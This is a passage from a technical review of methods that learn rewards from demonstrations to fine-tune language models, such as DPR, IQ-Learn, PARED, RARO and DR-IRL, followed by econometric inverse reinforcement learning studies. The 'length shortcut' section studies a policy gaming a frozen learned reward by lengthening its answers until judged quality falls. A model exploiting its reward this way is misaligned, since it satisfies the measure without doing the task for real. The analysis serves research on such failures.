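The paper justifies log π as a shaped version of the demonstrator's reward, with the same best policies. That argument does not extend to the reward obtained by subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability from log π. The subtraction reversed the order of two responses to the same prompt, which shaping can never do. The new reward measures the direction in which fine-tuning was moving the model, and the equivalence proof does not show that the demonstrator would want the model to move further in that direction.

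The paper's general guarantee for approximate rewards is that the true gain is at least the measured gain minus 2H times the largest error in any token's reward, where H is the maximum response length in tokens. With the experiments' limit of 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token would lower this bound by about 20. The guarantee is therefore too weak to justify the method, and the case for it depends on the experimental results.

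### The Dense-Path experiment

The training method is called Dense-Path REINFORCE (DPR). REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that raises or lowers the probability of each sampled token according to the reward that follows. DPR starts from the SFT model, samples one response to each prompt, scores every token with frozen copies of the final model and the checkpoint, and updates the policy. In the sky example, DPR would credit "It's" and "blue" with 1.16 each and the end token with 0.47.

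Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 prompts and responses from Open-Orca, a public dataset whose demonstrations come largely from other language models. They then ran DPR on the same prompts and compared it with SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) and GSIL (self-imitation learning), which also learn from demonstrations and the model's own samples.

GPT-4o judged each method's responses against the SFT model's on three sets of prompts, with ties counting as half a win. A fourth test, MT-Bench, scores conversations from 1 to 10. The table shows DPR's win rates as percentages.

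| Pretrained model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench score, SFT | MT-Bench score, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 5.74 | 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 6.83 | 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 5.23 | 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 5.32 | 5.54 |

DPR won about 61% of comparisons on average and had the highest win rate in all 12 cases. Its lead over the better of SPIN and GSIL ranged from 1 to 6 points. On MT-Bench, GSIL narrowly beat DPR with Gemma. The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so some of the smaller leads could be chance, but the improvement over SFT is too consistent to be chance.

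Sentence-level REINFORCE used the same total reward as DPR but credited all of it to every token. The two methods update the model in the same direction on average, because the reward collected before a token does not depend on that token. Scoring tokens separately therefore adds no information to this calculation and can only reduce noise. It improved results by 0.6 to 5.8 points with three of the models. With Mistral, the sentence-level version fell slightly below SFT while DPR won about 60% of comparisons, so noise can have a large effect.

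Li, Vu and colleagues also give one example of token-level credit. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution to a wage problem, the reward dropped at the wrong digit. A single example cannot show how often the reward locates errors.

### The checkpoint makes the difference

The most informative ablation removed the checkpoint subtraction and used log π_SFT alone as the reward, which is the reward that the equivalence with IRL provides. The resulting models lost to plain SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons, with win rates between 40% and 51%. All of DPR's gain over SFT therefore depends on subtracting the checkpoint.

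Another variant restored the value terms V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) that shaping allows one to drop. Its win rates were 2 to 9 points lower than DPR's, although in theory the terms don't affect which policy is best. The paper attributes this to noise in V, which is plausible because SFT does not determine the level of the logits. The formula for this variant also leaves out the checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the two methods differ only in the value terms.

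Performance also depended on the choice of checkpoint and was best with one that had seen about half of the training examples. An earlier checkpoint gives large, noisy rewards, while a later one is so close to the final model that the difference between them almost vanishes. Discounting made the results worse, and γ = 1 was the best of the values from 0.93 upwards.

### Rewards in models without demonstrations of the task

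Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, extend the same argument to any model trained to predict the next token, including one trained only on web text. They treat the logits as Q-values and calculate the reward for each token as its logit minus V in the next state. Over a full response, these rewards add up to the response's log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so text that resembles the training data scores highly.

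They tested this reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best separately trained reward model in the comparison and 64.6% for the same Qwen model when asked directly whether each response was good. The new reward was far ahead on chat (84.7%, against 71.2% for the next best) but behind on mathematics and on the hardest pairs. Developers usually train instruction-following models on human preferences as well as on next-token prediction, so this result doesn't show what next-token prediction alone provides.

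The score used in the experiments also differs from the one in the theory. On RM-Bench, Li, Xu and colleagues multiplied the weight of each successive token by 0.93 until it reached a floor of 0.03, so the first 49 tokens of a 300-token response have about 65% of the total weight. Because the weights are unequal, the value terms don't cancel, and the score depends partly on the arbitrary level of the logits.

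For the reinforcement learning test, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, and a frozen copy of the same model supplied the reward. The trained model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Each token's weight in the reward was 0.95 times the previous token's, with no floor, so the 300th token counted less than a millionth as much as the first. In a solution of that length, the final answer has almost no effect on the reward. Any improvement must have come from how solutions begin, and the paper's sample responses fit this explanation. The original model starts a calculation, switches to Python code and invents the code's output, while the trained model starts by factorising the polynomial and solves the problem.

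The paper reports no run with a constant or random reward, a check that *TROFI* used for robots. Some of the gain may therefore not depend on this reward.

Li, Xu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why such training should help. If ε is the largest error in the model's log-probabilities, the cloned policy's shortfall is at most of order H²ε for responses of H tokens, and the shortfall after reinforcement learning is at most of order Hε. Both are upper limits, so they do not prove that the clone does worse. Foster and colleagues had already shown that limits quadratic in H can be too loose for cloning.

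### Where could an improvement come from?

A fitted policy summarizes the demonstrations, and log π is computed from that policy, so log π cannot contain any information about the demonstrations that the policy lacks. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to training with learned rewards in general in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They argue that passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from one's own model cannot create any.

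They also prove an exact version for preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses. If the possible reward models are the summed log-probabilities of the possible policies, then fitting a reward and finding its best maximum-entropy policy gives the same policy as fitting one directly to the preferences. The rewards that *Generalist Reward Models* extracts have this form, up to a constant for each prompt. With an entropy bonus of the matching size, the SFT model is already the best policy for its own reward, so further training on that reward would not change it.

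A policy can still improve without new information if it uses what it has differently. Suppose the demonstrators answer a question correctly 60% of the time and give each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. A perfect clone is also right 60% of the time, but a policy that maximises log π without an entropy bonus always gives the most common answer, so it is always right. This is called sharpening, and it works when the demonstrators' most common response is also their best one. If most of them share a misconception, the same training makes the model wrong every time. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for errors that match its learned patterns. They also observe that repeating the process achieves nothing, because the sharpened policy is already optimal for its own reward.

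Sharpening alone probably does not explain DPR's gains, since using only log π_SFT as the reward also encourages sharpening but produced no gain. Less randomness in choosing each token does not fully explain them either, because DPR still outperformed SFT on the LIMA prompts at several sampling temperatures.

In the example, the probability of "blue" was 0.25 halfway through training and 0.50 at the end. For that choice alone, with a penalty of weight 1 for moving away from the SFT model, the best policy under the difference reward gives "blue" a probability of 0.75. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to extrapolate the training trend, much as further fine-tuning might. Comparing the two saved models also shows what changed in the second half of training, which can't be recovered from the final model alone, though all of this information comes from the same demonstrations.

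On-policy correction is another candidate. During SFT, the model always predicts the next token of a text the demonstrator wrote. The Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* points out that SFT therefore never evaluates the model on its own generations, where small departures from the demonstrations can build up. Sampling from the model includes the states it reaches in training. But the reward in those states comes from networks that saw no demonstrations there either, so the correction is limited by how well those networks generalise.

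Keeping the new policy close to the SFT model through regularisation can prevent damage but cannot explain an improvement over that model, because the penalty is smallest when the policy does not change. DPR's penalty had a weight of only 0.00001, so the small learning rate and the length of training probably did more to keep the policy close to the SFT model.

Swamy and colleagues instead favour the explanation that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. A separately trained reward model may then learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are best under simple rules. They tested this by training Pythia models to summarise online posts using human preferences. One group learned directly from the preferences through DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For the other group, a reward model trained on the same preferences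 ranked 25 new summaries per prompt, and the best and worst became a new pair for the same DPO loss.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the directly trained 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of comparisons with human-written summaries, and 52.2% after a second pass over the data. Training on new samples reached a win rate of 56.1% when it started from the same SFT model and 59.3% when it started from the directly trained model.

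Swamy and colleagues then removed the supposed advantage of judging over writing in two tests. In the first, the summaries had only two words, so writing one was hardly harder than judging it. New samples raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward measured overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would need to know that summary and could copy it. The score was 0.352 with new samples and 0.354 without them.

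Both tests still used on-policy sampling, so sampling alone is not enough to produce a gain. The researchers also report evidence that none of five other factors, including easier optimisation and better regularisation, fully explains the gap, though they concede that these factors could contribute to it.

Their preferred explanation does not apply to DPR, because DPR's reward comes from the log-probabilities of two full-sized language models and so is no simpler than the policy. Sampling or regularisation alone cannot explain DPR's gain either, since both were still present when log π_SFT was the only reward. However, the bias towards short answers could have hidden some benefit from sampling in that test.

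Li, Vu and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would narrow down the remaining possibilities. Continuing SFT for the same amount of computation would show whether ordinary training produces the same gain. Reweighting the recorded responses using the difference between the final model and the checkpoint, without sampling new ones, would show whether the method needs on-policy sampling.

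## Fine-tuning experiments with rewards learned from demonstrations

Older experiments show that a language model can improve on SFT without sampling new text. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared SFT with offline IQ-Learn, which adds a penalty on the size of the implied reward to the SFT loss. A weight λ sets the penalty's strength, and λ = 0 gives ordinary SFT.

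This penalty doesn't rule out memorising the data, because a model that gives every recorded token a probability of 1 and keeps V at zero brings both the SFT loss and the penalty to zero. If the penalty protects against overfitting, it must do so by changing the course of training, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

### What the offline penalty gained

The researchers fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries and school mathematics. They also fine-tuned a small PaLM2 model on summaries of online posts, school mathematics and English-to-German translation. Offline IQ-Learn scored slightly higher than SFT on summaries and mathematics, and the translation results were clearer. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation. For each version of IQ-Learn, it gives the λ with the best validation score.

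| Method | λ | Validation BLEU | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 26.9 | 32.3 |
| Offline IQ-Learn | 0.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| IQ-Learn with 10% sampled text | 0.05 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| IQ-Learn with 20% sampled text | 0.1 | 29.5 | 34.5 |

The offline penalty raised the test score by 2.3 points, and sampling new translations gave no further improvement. With λ = 0 the sampled text has no effect on the loss, so the three runs at that setting should be equivalent. Their test scores differed by less than half a point, so the 2.3-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

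Much of IQ-Learn's benefit over SFT may come from better regularisation. SFT overfitted the translation data, so the researchers used early stopping. When they trained on small subsets of the news summaries, SFT's scores fell as training went on, but IQ-Learn's did not. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT did not give the same protection.

IQ-Learn's responses to a prompt also varied more than SFT's at similar quality. For the smallest T5 model on mathematics, online sampling increased this variety further but hardly changed accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that online sampling helps most when a learner can practise recovering from mistakes, but a model that only appends tokens can't delete a wrong one. In a small artificial maze, the online version's success rate was over 11% higher than the offline version's when the agent could step back after an error, and the difference was much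 smaller when it couldn't.

Sampling is also slow. For the largest T5 model, an update took 1.03 seconds with SFT and 1.36 seconds with IQ-Learn, and generating a batch of text took another 1.82 seconds. An online step therefore took about three times as long as an SFT step.

The researchers also tested the implied rewards of the online version. Across sampled responses, the rank correlation between total reward and the task's usual score was 0.64 for summaries of online posts, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. For SFT, the correlation was close to zero on every task. The researchers did not train a second policy on these rewards, so the offline gain is evidence that the fine-tuning loss is better but provides little evidence about whether a learned reward is useful.

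### Telling demonstrations from model outputs

A more direct way to get a reward is to train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D(x, y) that response y to prompt x is a demonstration and not one of the model's own outputs. Training maximises

E_demo[log D(x, y)] + E_model[log(1 − D(x, y))]

which is the objective of logistic regression with demonstrations labelled 1 and model outputs labelled 0. With equal numbers of each, unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the log-odds log D − log(1 − D) equal log p_demo(y | x) − log p_model(y | x). A response therefore gets a high reward if the demonstrators would write it much more often than the model would.

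The policy can then train on this reward, and the discriminator can train again on the policy's new outputs. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) alternates between these two steps.

A discriminator rewards whatever separates demonstrations from the model's answers, whether or not it makes a response better. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations and 70% of the model's answers are correct, while 40% of the demonstrations and 2% of the model's answers begin with "Certainly", a habit that has nothing to do with correctness. Being correct then raises the log-odds that a response is a demonstration by log(0.9/0.7) − log(0.1/0.3), or 1.35. Beginning with "Certainly" raises them by log(0.4/0.02) − log(0.6/0.98), or 3.49. A perfect discriminator would therefore score a wrong answer that begins with "Certainly" higher than a right answer that doesn't.

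GAIL has a similar problem with response length when every token receives its own reward. The policy can limit its losses by ending the response immediately if rewards are negative, or collect more reward by continuing to write if they are positive. Wulfmeier and colleagues used positive rewards, and their T5 summaries often reached the maximum length while quality fell. Adding the SFT loss to GAIL's objective reduced the problem, but the researchers found GAIL very hard to stabilise on PaLM2.

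### Choosing the comparison samples

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained GPT-2 on harmlessness prompts and Gemma 2B on helpfulness prompts, using demonstrations from GPT-4. A discriminator that compares GPT-4's text with a small model's text can succeed by recognising GPT-4's phrasing. To avoid this, they trained the discriminator on samples from the same model before and after SFT, labelled 0 and 1 respectively.

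They used the reward to rerank responses. The SFT model generated several candidates for each prompt, and the discriminator picked one. This choice of samples worked better than either version that used the GPT-4 demonstrations directly, as scored by publicly available reward models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reranked response beat the SFT model's ordinary response in 68% of harmlessness comparisons and lost in 18%. For helpfulness, it won 93% and lost 3%.

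Reranking uses more computation than generating one response, so a comparison with another reranker is fairer. Against a reward model trained on human preferences, the discriminator's choices won 42% to 23% on harmlessness and lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness, with the rest tied. That is a good result for a method without preference labels, although GPT-4 both generated the demonstrations and judged the outcome.

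This choice of samples removes only the features of GPT-4's text that the small model fails to copy. If SFT teaches the model to begin 40% of its answers with "Certainly", that habit still separates the two sets just as strongly. A perfect discriminator between the two sets would have log-odds of log π_SFT − log π_original. This is DPR's reward with the original model in place of the halfway checkpoint, and one could calculate it from the two models without training a discriminator.

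### PARED: a reward with eight inputs

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead limit the discriminator's input. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), reduces each response to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model, Gemma 3 27B, assigns from 1 to 10. Five describe the mix of topics in the text, based on which words tend to occur together. The last is the response's length in tokens.

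The discriminator is a logistic regression on these eight numbers, their squares and the products of every pair, which makes 44 terms in all:

D = σ(w · P₂(φ) + b), r = log D

φ is the list of eight numbers, P₂ expands it into the 44 terms, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. An analyst can read the weights w to see what the reward favours. If the demonstrations and the model's outputs have the same averages for all 44 terms, the best discriminator gives 0.5 to every response and the reward provides no further training signal, even if the texts differ in other ways.

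The main experiment asked one model to answer the same prompts differently for adults and for children. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrator was GPT-5.1, following separate instructions for each audience. Training on Qwen2.5-3B proceeded as follows:

1. Sample responses from the starting model and fit one discriminator for each audience.
2. Sample four new responses to each prompt in a batch.
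3. Refit the discriminators, giving half the weight to the original data and half to recent responses and the matching demonstrations.
4. Score the new responses with log D, and raise the probability of those that score above the average for their prompt. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,250 updates.

Wiliński and colleagues compared PARED with two other training methods. The first, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of responses by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. In each pair, the preferred response was the demonstration and the other was one that Qwen had written earlier. The second method used the average of Gemma's two scores as the reward, with no discriminator.

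Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and excluded the pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The table gives win rates after training on 4,000 demonstrations.

| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
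| None | (reference) | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemma's scores alone | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

SFT followed by PARED did best for both audiences, reaching 80.1% for adults and 91.5% for children. Counting ties as half a win gives 73.9% for SFT, 77.1% for SFT then DPO, and 81.3% for SFT then PARED. SFT then PARED clearly improves on SFT alone, but its 95% interval overlaps slightly with that of SFT then DPO. Without SFT first, PARED did worse than SFT alone.

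With only 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of comparisons, PARED alone 64.6%, and SFT then PARED 65.5%. The learned reward seems more useful than SFT when demonstrations are scarce. However, training on Gemma's scores alone, without demonstrations, reached 72.4% with the larger set of prompts. PARED's advantage over SFT in the small test could therefore come more from Gemma's scores than from the 500 demonstrations.

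### Reranking and other models

A separate test used the reward only to choose between responses. The discriminators distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from the outputs of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, fairly well, ranking the demonstration above the output in 83% of pairs for adults and 91% for children. But when they picked the best of 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, their choice beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of comparisons. For adults the figure was 54.1%, within the range of chance.

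Wiliński and colleagues point out that the 16 candidates were rather alike. In another of their tests, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the audience instructions and one with neutral ones, and the discriminator ranked the intended response higher only 68% of the time. A further reason may be that much of the original separation reflected which model wrote the text.

The researchers repeated the training on Gemma 3 4B with the same demonstrations. They also repeated it on Qwen, using prompts from the general instruction dataset UltraFeedback and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2. Each win rate is again measured against the original model.

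| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED alone | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| SFT then PARED | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| SFT then Gemma 27B's scores alone | 75.9% | Not reported |

PARED improved on SFT in both cases, but the best order of training differed between them. On UltraFeedback, starting with SFT gave a lower win rate than PARED alone, although the intervals overlap. On Gemma, the gain over SFT was almost entirely in the responses for children, and training directly on the larger Gemma model's scores worked much better than PARED.

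### The length shortcut

Because PARED's features are explicit, one can see how a policy exploits the reward. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once, froze them, and trained the SFT version of Qwen against them. The adult discriminator had a weight of 2.57 on length, measured in units of 2,048 tokens, and 2.75 on its square. During training, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Ignoring the terms that combine length with other features, this growth raises the log-odds of "demonstration" by about 2.4, which multiplies the odds by more than ten.

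By the end of training, the frozen discriminators scored the model's responses as more like demonstrations than the real demonstrations about 92% of the time. However, the model's win rate under the judge fell from 79.0% after SFT to 58.1%.

Refitting the discriminators prevented this. Once long responses became common in the policy's output, length no longer distinguished demonstrations from that output, so its weight could fall. At the end of training, responses averaged 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. In direct comparisons, the policy trained with refitting beat the one trained without it 84.2% of the time.

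Removing length from the features worked almost as well. With the other seven features, the win rate after SFT was 83.7% with frozen discriminators and 84.6% with refitting. PARED starting from the original model also reached 84.6% with these seven features, compared with 72.1% with all eight. The researchers judged the seven-feature and eight-feature results in separate batches, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that including one poorly chosen feature can lower the win rate more than skipping SFT does.

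A neural discriminator based on raw text could also reward long answers, as in the length experiment, but without an obvious weight to inspect. Refitting would still help against a shortcut that the policy overuses, but it can't correct a fault that the discriminator's inputs don't reveal. For example, PARED gives two responses with the same eight numbers the same reward, even if one contains an error that Gemma missed.

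### Where did PARED's gain come from?

The paper's measurements for the most successful run do not support the simplest explanation of its improvement, that PARED made Qwen's responses more like the demonstrations. After SFT, the discriminators already performed little better than chance, and the statistical distance between the model's features and the demonstrators' was small. During PARED training, that distance tripled from 0.0075 to 0.0236 while judged quality improved.

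Gemma's scores may account for some of the improvement, since they add Gemma's judgments to what is in the demonstrations. On Qwen, however, training on the plain average of these scores lowered the SFT model's win rate, while PARED raised it, so the weights learned from demonstrations contributed something. Both runs received the same number of updates, so extra training on new samples is not enough by itself. On Gemma 3 4B, the plain average worked better than the learned weights.

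The amount of training still differs greatly between SFT and SFT then PARED. SFT passed once through 4,000 demonstrations. PARED then generated about 80,000 responses, each scored twice by a model nine times the size of the policy. A longer SFT run would test whether training that uses less compute than PARED closes some of the gap, and a constant or random reward would test for other effects of the training procedure. The reported comparisons include neither.

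The final judge, Gemini, is also a language model. Its instructions put safety first and helpfulness second, which is close to what the two Gemma scores measure, so it could be expected to favor a policy trained on those scores. It may also favor slightly longer answers, and the best policy's responses grew by about 95 tokens. Wiliński and colleagues note that using a different model as judge reduces the risk of circularity, but this does not remove any preferences the two models share. The paper's intervals account for the limited number of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

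### Scaling the reward by difficulty

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used learned rewards to train a language model to refuse harmful requests. The model wrote its own demonstrations for 1,000 requests in each of seven categories, such as privacy and physical harm. Each demonstration consisted of a few short reasoning steps followed by a refusal. They then trained a separate reward model for each category to score the demonstration above the language model's current response.

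Their method, DR-IRL, multiplies the size of each policy update by two factors. The first depends on how different the model's response is from the demonstration:

σ(δ) / σ(average δ)

where δ is 1 minus the similarity of the two texts. The second depends on the gap between their rewards, averaged over the category. The table gives scores from StrongReject, a test of resistance to attempts to trick a model into helping with harmful requests, where 1 is best.

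| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.470 | 0.495 |
| Reinforcement learning with preference-based data | 0.811 | 0.516 |
| Learned reward without scaling | 0.892 | 0.596 |
| Learned reward with scaling | 0.936 | 0.880 |

Only the last two rows isolate a single change. The SFT and reinforcement learning baselines used a different dataset, built from existing preference collections, so their lower scores don't show that learning a reward makes better use of the same demonstrations.

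The effect of scaling is also hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues say it concentrates on the hardest cases, but they also say that a larger first factor marks easier ones. The formula gives a bigger update when the difference from the demonstration is bigger. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, the first factor can only range from about 0.68 to 1.46, and the second factor is the same for every prompt in a category. Such mild adjustments could plausibly produce the small gain on Llama. The jump from 0.596 to 0.880 on Qwen is surprisingly large, and repeated runs would help show how much of it is due to the scaling.

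### Learning to reason without a verifier

Demonstrations of reasoning tasks often contain only a question and a final answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these pairs can teach a model to produce the answer, but not the reasoning that leads to it. Training the model to maximize the answer's total probability would require summing over every possible line of reasoning, which is impractical. The usual alternative is to let the model reason freely and reward it when a verifier, a program that checks answers, accepts the result.

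*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), which replaces the verifier with a critic. The critic sees two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward if it picks correctly, and the policy receives one if the critic picks the policy's answer. Each receives a smaller reward for a tie. One language model plays both roles, and a store of old answers keeps the critic from losing its ability to detect mistakes it has already learned to spot.

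The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, where the task is to make 24 from four whole numbers, and on DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | SFT | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
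| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The gains over SFT are large, but SFT is a weak baseline here. It trains the model only on the experts' answers, and on Countdown a larger reasoning-token budget did not improve its results. On DeepMath, the 7B model scored 44.2% before SFT and lower afterward. Part of RARO's advantage comes from letting the model reason at all. The other methods in the table better show what the critic adds, since several of them also train the model to reason.

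In mathematics, the expert's answer may act much like an answer key, since a critic that sees both answers can often check whether they agree without solving the problem. When the critic judged each answer without an expert answer for comparison, accuracy at 1.5B fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, close to SFT's 35.7%. Removing the store of old answers lowered accuracy even more.

In poetry writing, where there is no single correct answer, RARO's 7B model won 25.0% of comparisons with the experts' poems, against 5.9% for SFT, with GPT-5 as the judge. The same caution about model judges applies, but a critic that only checked whether answers matched could not have produced this result.

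RARO learns to compare answers rather than scoring each one separately. These comparisons are still useful without an expert answer. Cai and colleagues had the critic run a knockout tournament between 16 of the policy's own answers, which raised accuracy on DeepMath to 53.6% with the 1.5B model and 57.9% with the 3B model.

### Sampling, other labels and model size

The next table sorts these studies and the DPR experiment by what each method needed besides demonstrations. The sizes listed are for the models whose responses each method was meant to improve.

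| Method | Model size | New text sampled in training? | Other supervision | Comparison with SFT on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IQ-Learn | 250M to 3B | No | None | Small gains, clearest in translation |
| Online IQ-Learn | 250M to 3B | Yes | None | Similar quality to offline, with more variety |
| InverseRLignment | GPT-2 and 2B | Yes, for the reward only | None | Large gains from reranking |
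| DPR | 4B to 8B | Yes | None | About 61% of comparisons won |
| RARO | 1.5B to 7B | Yes | None | Large gains, but SFT learned no reasoning |
| PARED | 3B and 4B | Yes | Scores from a 27B model | Gains after SFT in all three settings |
| DR-IRL | 7B and 8B | Yes | Text-similarity measure | Not tested |

Offline IQ-Learn beats SFT without sampling, but the larger gains all come from methods that sample. Several of those methods also have other advantages over SFT, such as selecting from many candidates, generating reasoning, or using a second model's evaluations. DPR is the clearest case of a gain from a sampling method that uses no outside scores, but its reward depended on a checkpoint subtraction that does not come from IRL theory.

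None of these studies trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters. In the PARED and InverseRLignment experiments, the demonstrators were also much stronger than the models being trained. A small model can improve greatly by imitating GPT-5.1, but the developer of a leading model may have no better model to imitate. Human experts could provide the demonstrations instead, but their writing differs from a model's in many ways that a discriminator could detect and reward.

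A more capable policy might also find shortcuts that a 3B model doesn't. Qwen learned to exploit response length in only 1,250 updates, and this exploitation was easy to notice because length was one of eight named features. A subtler weakness in a helpfulness score could go unnoticed for longer.

On DeepMath, RARO's lead over SFT grew from 5.6 points at 1.5B to 15.2 at 7B, but the gap between RARO and training with a verifier narrowed from 9.6 points to 6.7, then widened to 8.7. PARED's results differed more between Qwen at 3B and Gemma at 4B than the difference in size could easily explain. Neither pattern is a sound basis for predicting how learned rewards would compare with SFT in a model a hundred times larger.

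## Records of real behaviour without a known reward

The best-known attempt to recover a reward from real records is Rust's 1987 study of bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Harold Zurcher, who managed the city's bus maintenance, either kept a bus's engine or replaced it, and Rust had the mileage and replacement records. The state in the main model was a single number, the mileage since the last replacement.

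Rust estimated the cost of a replacement and a monthly running cost that rises with mileage. The running cost includes losses that don't appear on any invoice, such as the passenger goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Nobody knew the true running cost, so Rust could not check his estimate against it.

The choices imply these costs only under further assumptions, one of which is that a replacement costs the same at any mileage. Since a new engine also resets the mileage to zero, Q(x, replace) is then the same at every mileage x, and the maximum-entropy equations give

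V(x) = constant − log π(replace | x)

Suppose a manager replaces 1% of engines a month at 100,000 miles and 10% at 200,000. The value of having the older engine is then lower by log(0.10/0.01), or 2.3. But if worn engines sold for less as scrap, so that replacing the older one cost 1 more, the same choices would imply a difference of 3.3.

An analyst can also set the reward for replacement to zero and measure running costs relative to it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes Rust's normalisation in these terms. Either way, the estimates are in units set by the scale of the model's random term, so converting them to dollars requires an outside figure, such as the price of an engine.

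### Hidden reasons and the entropy bonus

Rust's model is a dynamic discrete-choice model, and Kang proves in three steps that such models match the maximum-entropy model. Each action's total value is Q(s, a) plus an independent Gumbel shock, which the analyst doesn't see. Leaving aside a constant that makes the shocks average zero, the probability that every total is below some number z is

Πₐ exp(−exp(Q(s, a) − z)) = exp(−exp(V(s) − z)), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

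The best total therefore also follows a Gumbel distribution, with location V(s). A similar calculation shows that action a is best with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the maximum-entropy policy.

The third step explains the entropy bonus. When the agent chooses action a, the shock to that action averages −log π(a | s). If the manager replaces an engine in only 1% of months, his unseen reasons for replacing it are worth 4.6 on average in those months. Averaging over all the actions gives the entropy, −Σ π log π. The same term therefore represents a taste for randomness in one model and the benefit of acting on information the analyst lacks in the other.

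The proof requires new, independent shocks every month. Neither model allows for information that persists, such as a manager hearing a knock in an engine that will probably still be knocking next month.

### Which routes airlines enter

Geng and colleagues applied DeepPQR to a larger problem, the decisions of 11 airlines to enter or stay out of 1,770 markets, each linking two of the 60 busiest metropolitan areas in the United States. The data combined public flight schedules with government records on the airlines. The state included the characteristics of both cities, the airline and its competitors. Neural networks represented the reward. Staying out of a market was the anchor, with a reward of zero.

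That anchor is reasonable for an airline considering a new route, but less clearly so for one already flying it, which might lose airport gates or have to pay to end contracts if it left.

The researchers had no record of the true profits, so they used three indirect checks. First, the five markets with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub, where connecting flights should cost less to run. But if American often enters those markets, a reward based only on how often it makes each choice would also favour them, so this check can't show that the estimated rewards reflect profit.

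In the second check, DeepPQR predicted the airlines' decisions better than a method with a linear reward. The third check raised the number of non-stop competitors in the 2015 data from five to nine and recalculated the decisions. Most airlines became less likely to enter, especially the smaller ones, as earlier economic research would suggest.

American Airlines was the exception, as its predicted probability of entry rose with the number of competitors. Geng and colleagues suspect that this reflects unobserved confounders rather than a preference for competition. These are missing factors that affect both the number of competitors and American's choices. Strong demand on a route, for example, could attract both American and its rivals. The researchers suggest using an instrumental variable, which would affect American's decision only by changing the number of competitors.

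### A missing variable that looks like a preference

The airline result was suspicious because it contradicted common sense. A similar error in medical records could look entirely plausible.

Suppose doctors give a blood-thinning drug to 90% of patients with a low risk of bleeding and 10% of those with a high risk, regardless of age. The records include age but not bleeding risk, which is high for 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. Older patients then receive the drug 26% of the time and younger ones 74%. An analyst who ignores later consequences would estimate the reward for treatment, relative to no treatment, as log(0.26/0.74), or −1.05, for older patients and +1.05 for younger ones, so the doctors would seem to care less about treating older patients.

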